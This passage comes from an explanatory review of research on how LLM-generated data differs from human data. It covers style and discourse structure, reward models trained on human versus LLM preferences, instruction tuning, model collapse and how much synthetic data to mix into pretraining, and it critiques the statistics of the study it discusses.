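| Irony | 23.3 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| Joy | 27.3 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Metaphor | 13.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Sadness | 5.8 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Only the difference in formality is clear in both comparisons. GPT-4's posts contain more joy and metaphor than the human posts, but across all the datasets the machine texts contain slightly less of each. So the finding that machine text is more metaphorical applies to GPT-4's social-media posts, not to machine text in general.

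"Under the Surface" lists among its main findings that generated texts frequently lack "humor and sarcasm". Its irony figures support this only when all the datasets are included, where the rate of irony is about five points lower in generated text than in human text. On social media alone, people and GPT-4 were ironic equally often. Das, Kang and colleagues chose to focus on the social media posts because the irony classifier was trained mainly on social media, so it should work best there. None of the classifiers measured humor.

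Two sets of posts can contain the same amount of irony but use it in different places. In posts meant to be fun, GPT-4 expressed more joy and less irony than people did. It also wrote neutrally about conflict more often and expressed less anger in posts about power. These comparisons within each label support the claim in "Under the Surface" that the model has a shallow sense of which emotion suits which occasion better than the totals do.

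The label "formal" also needs careful interpretation. One person wrote "Guysss please sponsor me and give as much as you can" about a climb up Mount Snowdon. GPT-4's version begins "Guess who's cycling 50 miles for environmental initiatives? That's right, me!" The classifier labelled GPT-4's post formal, though few readers would. It seems to have responded to tidy spelling and punctuation.

A closer reading of 110 pairs with different formality labels supports this. GPT-4 had standardised the punctuation in 52% of them and dropped conversational fillers such as "you know" in about a fifth. The team read only pairs that the classifier had labelled differently, so these percentages don't describe the posts as a whole.

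### How texts are put together

The other test of prose concerned discourse structure, or how the parts of a text relate to each other. A program called a discourse parser splits a text into phrases and links them with relations such as "Temporal" (one thing happens after another) or "Elaboration" (one part adds detail to another). It then links these groups to each other until the whole text forms a tree.

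In the review "We ordered at six. The soup came at seven. It was a shambles," a parser might join the first two sentences with a Temporal relation and attach the third to the pair as an Evaluation. Researchers call small patterns like this one, which could recur in many texts, motifs. Das and colleagues counted how often each motif occurred in a text, divided the count by the number of links in that text so that long texts would not dominate, and averaged the results for each kind of writing.

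The structure of human writing varied more from one kind of writing to another than that of generated text, which kept much the same patterns in every setting. Formal human writing had more motifs that join small units into larger ones than casual human writing did. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, people used more Temporal and Evaluation relations, while machine-written reviews had more Background about the place. Some of these differences could come from the parser, if it handles untidy casual writing worse than clean prose.

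Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) found broadly similar results in a much larger study, *Domain Regeneration*. They gave models the opening of a news or Wikipedia article, or the title of a thread from the forum "Explain Like I'm 5", and had them write the rest. They compared the generated text with the human originals on five measures, including reading level and the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree.

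The texts from Llama models varied less than the human ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and source, all except tree depth on the forum. On most measures, they also had fewer unusually complex cases. Their averages were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the human ones, so the generated texts were not simply easier or harder to read. The main models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.3, and Ju and colleagues found mostly similar trends in Mistral's models.

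Das and colleagues compared one kind of writing with another, while Ju and colleagues measured the spread within each kind. A model could write news and reviews quite differently and still make all its reviews alike. Someone who wants to replace human text with generated text would need to check both the differences between kinds of writing and the variety within each.

These differences are between collections of texts and may not show up in a particular passage. According to *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026), even fully machine-written texts can contain stretches that are hard to tell from human writing. Reading a few samples, or running them through a detector, is therefore a poor way to check whether a whole dataset has lost variety.

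For free-form text, Das and colleagues suggest putting relevant examples and details of the subject area into the prompt. They also suggest generating several candidates and ranking them by features such as formality. To evaluate the results, they would add formality scores and motif counts to the usual metrics, which mostly measure overlap in wording. Ranking may be more promising than adding examples, because every GPT-4 post in the Workers comparison already came from a prompt with a human example.

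## Training models on generated data and feedback

Das and colleagues looked for second-order effects in separate experiments on labels, preferences, instructions and free-form text.

### A classifier trained on labels

The researchers trained RoBERTa to predict every annotator's label for a text, with a separate output (a "head") for each annotator. They used two penalties for wrong predictions. Cross-entropy grows as a head gives the correct label a lower probability. Wasserstein distance grows as the prediction moves further from the correct label on the scale, so mistaking "almost no one believes this" for "universally true" incurs a larger penalty than mistaking it for "people occasionally think this".

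The trained classifier predicted the common labels more often than they appeared in its training data. "Under the Surface" concludes that training amplifies the bias toward majority opinions and sometimes removes minority opinions entirely. The evidence is a set of charts of label distributions, without accuracy figures. The paper also gives the data split as 90-10-10, which adds to 110%.

Some amplification would probably occur with human labels too. Suppose 60% of annotators call a certain kind of post offensive, and their labels reach the heads in random order. Each head learns a probability of about 60% for "offensive". If each returns its most likely label, all return "offensive", and a 60–40 split becomes unanimous even though the classifier learned the right probabilities.

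An experiment in the appendix fits this explanation. The team sorted each text's labels from lowest to highest before training, so that the first head only had to learn the lowest label. If people label a post 0, 1 and 1, the first head always gets the 0 and can learn to differ from the others. Sorting reduced the skew on Sentiment and GHC but made no difference on datasets where one label was already far more common than the rest. Sorting is an easy way to keep a realistic spread of labels, but the heads then no longer represent particular annotators.

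### Reward models trained on preferences

For each of the preference datasets P2C and CoBBLEr, Das and colleagues trained one RoBERTa reward model on the human preferences and another on the LLM preferences. They then tested each model on both kinds of preference from the same dataset. They measured accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions, and loss, which also depends on the model's confidence and is better when lower.

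| Trained on | Tested on | P2C accuracy | P2C loss | CoBBLEr accuracy | CoBBLEr loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.49 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Human | LLM | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LLM | Human | 0.34 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| LLM | LLM | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Models trained on LLM preferences predicted human preferences less accurately than human-trained models did, by 15 points on P2C and 11 points on CoBBLEr. But the human-trained models did about as badly on LLM preferences, scoring 0.33 on P2C and 0.67 on CoBBLEr. The test shows that the two kinds of judgment differ, but it does not establish which is better. The mismatch is still a problem for a developer who wants to predict what people like.

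The paper also suggests that LLM preferences are easier to learn, because the models trained and tested on them had the highest accuracy. These models were the most accurate on P2C but not on CoBBLEr, where human preferences gave an accuracy of 0.80 and LLM preferences 0.75.

The P2C models were weak. Judges could choose either sentence or call a tie, and a model that gives these three answers equal probability has a loss of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The model trained and tested on human preferences picked the right answer 49% of the time, but it had the same loss, so its probabilities were no better overall than equal ones. The LLM-trained model had a loss of 2.0 on human preferences, which means that it was often confidently wrong.

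The experiment stops before anyone trains a chatbot, so the results from these small classifiers are little guide to how feedback would change a large one. A consistent mistake in a reward model, such as scoring strong words too highly, could do a lot of damage because feedback training would reward it repeatedly, while scattered mistakes might largely cancel out. Two reward models with the same accuracy in the table could therefore have very different effects on a chatbot.

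*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI feedback as biased wherever, for a given prompt and pair of responses, the probability that an AI judge prefers the first response differs from the probability that a person does. Collecting more AI feedback doesn't remove this bias. If people prefer an answer 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 90% of the time, a million more AI labels will only give a more precise estimate of the judge's 90%.

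Recent reward models still depend heavily on people. *RightDiff* (2026) drew about 109,000 training pairs from public sources, including one with preferences and written reasons from professional annotators and another that combines automatic filtering with human verification. Each code pair contains a corrected program and a broken one. The creators of those pairs removed giveaways, such as comments about the error, so that a model can't learn to choose by surface cues, a weakness that Das and colleagues suspected in GPT-3.

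*WildReward* (2026) matched or beat conventional reward models without using annotated preference pairs. It still relied on human judgment, because it learned from the reactions of real users in their conversations with chatbots. None of these papers settles whether human or AI feedback makes the better chatbot, but they show several ways to get human feedback besides paying annotators to compare answers.

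### Llama 2 trained on instructions

The instruction experiment is closer to how developers build chatbots. The team trained Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, repeated this with three random samples per dataset, and averaged the scores. It tested the models on FLAN 2021 and Instructions in the Wild, which the paper describes as both human-written. It scored each answer by its word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE F1) and by cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning.

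| Training data | Source | FLAN, overlap | FLAN, similarity | Wild, overlap | Wild, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Human | 0.139 | 0.339 | 0.085 | 0.424 |
| Supernatural Instructions | Human | 0.081 | 0.229 | 0.048 | 0.281 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Model | 0.121 | 0.304 | 0.191 | 0.638 |
| Self-Instruct | Model | 0.051 | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.244 |

The table in "Under the Surface" contradicts its text, which says that both human datasets scored higher than both generated ones. On FLAN, Cleaned Alpaca beat Supernatural Instructions on both measures, and on Instructions in the Wild it beat both human datasets by a wide margin. The human datasets have a higher average overlap on FLAN (0.110 against 0.086 for the generated ones) because Self-Instruct did so badly. The gap between the two generated datasets is larger than the gap between human and generated data.

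SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned* describes Cleaned Alpaca as a curated version of Alpaca that corrects made-up facts, empty outputs and wrong answers. The dataset's good results may therefore be due as much to correcting the generated data as to generating it. It is not entirely clear which dataset the team used, because the main text and the table name Cleaned Alpaca but an appendix names GPT-4-LLM.

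Cleaned Alpaca's large win on Instructions in the Wild should also be given less weight. *Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets* (2024) gives this collection as an example of prompts that users shared together with a model's responses. If the reference answers came from a model, the test would favour answers that sound like a model's, and therefore Cleaned Alpaca.

Word overlap is a crude measure on FLAN too. If the reference answer is "yes" and a model writes "Yes, the two sentences mean the same thing", only one of the eight words matches, so the answer scores 0.22. A model trained to give short answers would score higher than one trained to explain its answers, even if both were always right. The researchers also read 50 of the FLAN answers and found significantly more made-up content from the models trained on generated data. This is better evidence for their view than the scores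 are, though 50 is a small sample.

To isolate the effect of errors, the team made versions of Dolly, Supernatural Instructions and Cleaned Alpaca in which half of the 10,000 answers were wrong. A program swapped "True" for "False" or changed numbers, and GPT-4 rewrote longer answers to make them incorrect. The model trained on the corrupted Supernatural Instructions did worse than the one trained on the original. People wrote the original dataset, so the drop in performance must come from the wrong answers, not machine authorship. The result supports checking data whether people or models wrote it, but the experiment didn't measure how much harm the milder errors in real generated datasets do.

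### Classifiers trained on posts

For free-form text, Das and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers to recognise the social purpose of a post, such as fun, conflict or power. They trained one on human posts and one on GPT-4's versions, then tested both on human posts. The classifier trained on generated posts did worse, as an earlier study of the same data had found. Its F1 score was lower by 0 to 0.2, depending on the label. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses posts with the label or applies it to the wrong ones.

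The team then asked whether the labels with the biggest losses were also the ones where GPT-4's style differed most from people's. For each label, they counted the pairs in which only one of the two posts had a given feature. The loss correlated with the difference in joy (0.75), neutral tone (0.76), metaphor (0.80) and sadness (0.81).

These correlations look strong, but each is calculated from only one data point per label. With nine labels, for example, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.75 would run from about 0.17 to 0.94. The researchers also tested only the five features that differed most, so a smaller difference might predict the loss equally well. The fifth feature, which showed no significant correlation, was presumably formality, since the researchers describe that as the most consistent difference between the human and machine posts.

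Another possible explanation is that some labels are harder to write for. If GPT-4's posts about power often didn't fit the label, they would differ in emotion from the human ones, and the classifier would learn the wrong thing from them. Making the posts sadder or more metaphorical would not fix the mismatch. Das and colleagues say that a larger, systematic study is necessary.

### Model collapse over many generations

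All four experiments involve one round of training, but the paper warns more broadly about model collapse over repeated rounds. A model produces rare things less often than they occur in its training data, so each generation of models loses a little more of them, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one text in 10,000 expresses an unusual opinion, and each model trains on 10,000 texts sampled from its predecessor. There is about a 37% chance that the first sample contains no such text, in which case no later model can learn the opinion from the data. *Position* (2025) analyses this kind of process and finds that it must eventually end with a single outcome. But the expected number of generations grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so in this simple model total collapse poses virtually no present threat, though rare things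 can disappear much sooner. A separate paper, *Position* (2026), argues that this would hurt low-resource and marginalized communities most, because generated content more easily overwhelms a small body of real text.

In the simple process, each generation also discards the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when developers keep the human data and add generated data to it. This is closer to what happens in practice, since old web pages and books remain available after a new model comes out.

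In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave a more pessimistic result. They proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a model can stop improving with more training data if even 1% of that data is generated. The two results are compatible because keeping the human data can stop errors from growing without guaranteeing that they continue to shrink.

Keeping old data may not protect every skill either. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) used a method from educational testing to estimate which mathematical skills Llama 3 had mastered before and after training on accumulated generated data. According to the paper, drift over repeated rounds can reduce a model's coverage of rarer abilities. An average score could hide this loss, much as overall accuracy hides missing minority labels.

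### How much generated data to mix in

Larger experiments have since tested mixtures directly, mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared ordinary web text with web pages that a model had rephrased and with textbooks that a model had written from scratch. The lead author is Feiyang Kang, not Dongyeop Kang of the Minnesota group.

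Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training set was large. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text, and small models with little data did best with under 5% of them. The researchers see no sign of model collapse with rephrased text, but say the textbook results fit the predictions of model collapse. They tested only one round of training.

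Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that a much higher share of generated text worked best, between 60% and 80%. They had models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, maths problems or lists of questions and answers. All four formats worked better mixed half and half with web text than alone. Training on tutorials alone gave a score of 12.32, compared with 14.30 for the mixture and 13.77 for the best ordinary web dataset.

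The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Feiyang Kang's team measured how well a model predicts a broad range of text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions. Training on web pages rewritten as questions and answers prepares a model well for such tests, and Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing this with better data in general. Their generated formats also did worse than web text on two commonsense tests. Both studies favour mixing generated text with web text, but there is no single safe percentage of generated text.

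Niklaus and colleagues also found that variety can matter more than correctness. Their generator Qwen 3 always produced a maths problem with a separate solution. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet its data trained the better model. In a sample of 1,000 texts, 115 of Qwen's began with identical words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks may also have helped.

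Das and colleagues couldn't test whether generated data still helps as the amount grows. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) partly answers this question for cases where human text runs short. Rephrasing a limited collection in new ways was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating it, without signs of collapse. The models had at most two billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest models.

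Developers already use generated data on a much larger scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over eight trillion tokens to pretrain Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Since most of this data derives from existing web pages, it isn't the closed loop that Das, Kang and colleagues feared in 2024.

### Hybrid data, human checks and documentation

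"Under the Surface" recommends hybrid data, including annotated model output and human text that a model has improved. The pretraining results support mixing and rephrasing, and Cleaned Alpaca is at least suggestive evidence that correcting model output helps. The authors also suggest starting with a small, high-quality set of difficult examples for evaluation. This seems a good use of a limited budget, because a few hundred reliable human examples can expose problems in a much larger generated set.

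Das, Kang and colleagues' advice to validate generated data against human data is harder to follow at scale. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts on responsible AI. The builders used generated data at nearly every stage of development. They mostly validated it by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing", and they struggled to define good data. Researchers have similar trouble. Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, in *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, analysed 52 papers and found no consistent standards for human evaluation.

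Finally, Das and colleagues ask the creators of datasets to document where the data came from, how they collected and filtered it, whose perspectives it represents, and what errors and biases they know of. Kapania and colleagues report that a November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly recommended that developers describe how they generated training data and name the models they used. In the instruction experiment, for example, a clear record of who wrote the answers in Instructions in the Wild would let a reader tell whether Cleaned Alpaca's best result came from better answers or from a test that favoured a model's style.
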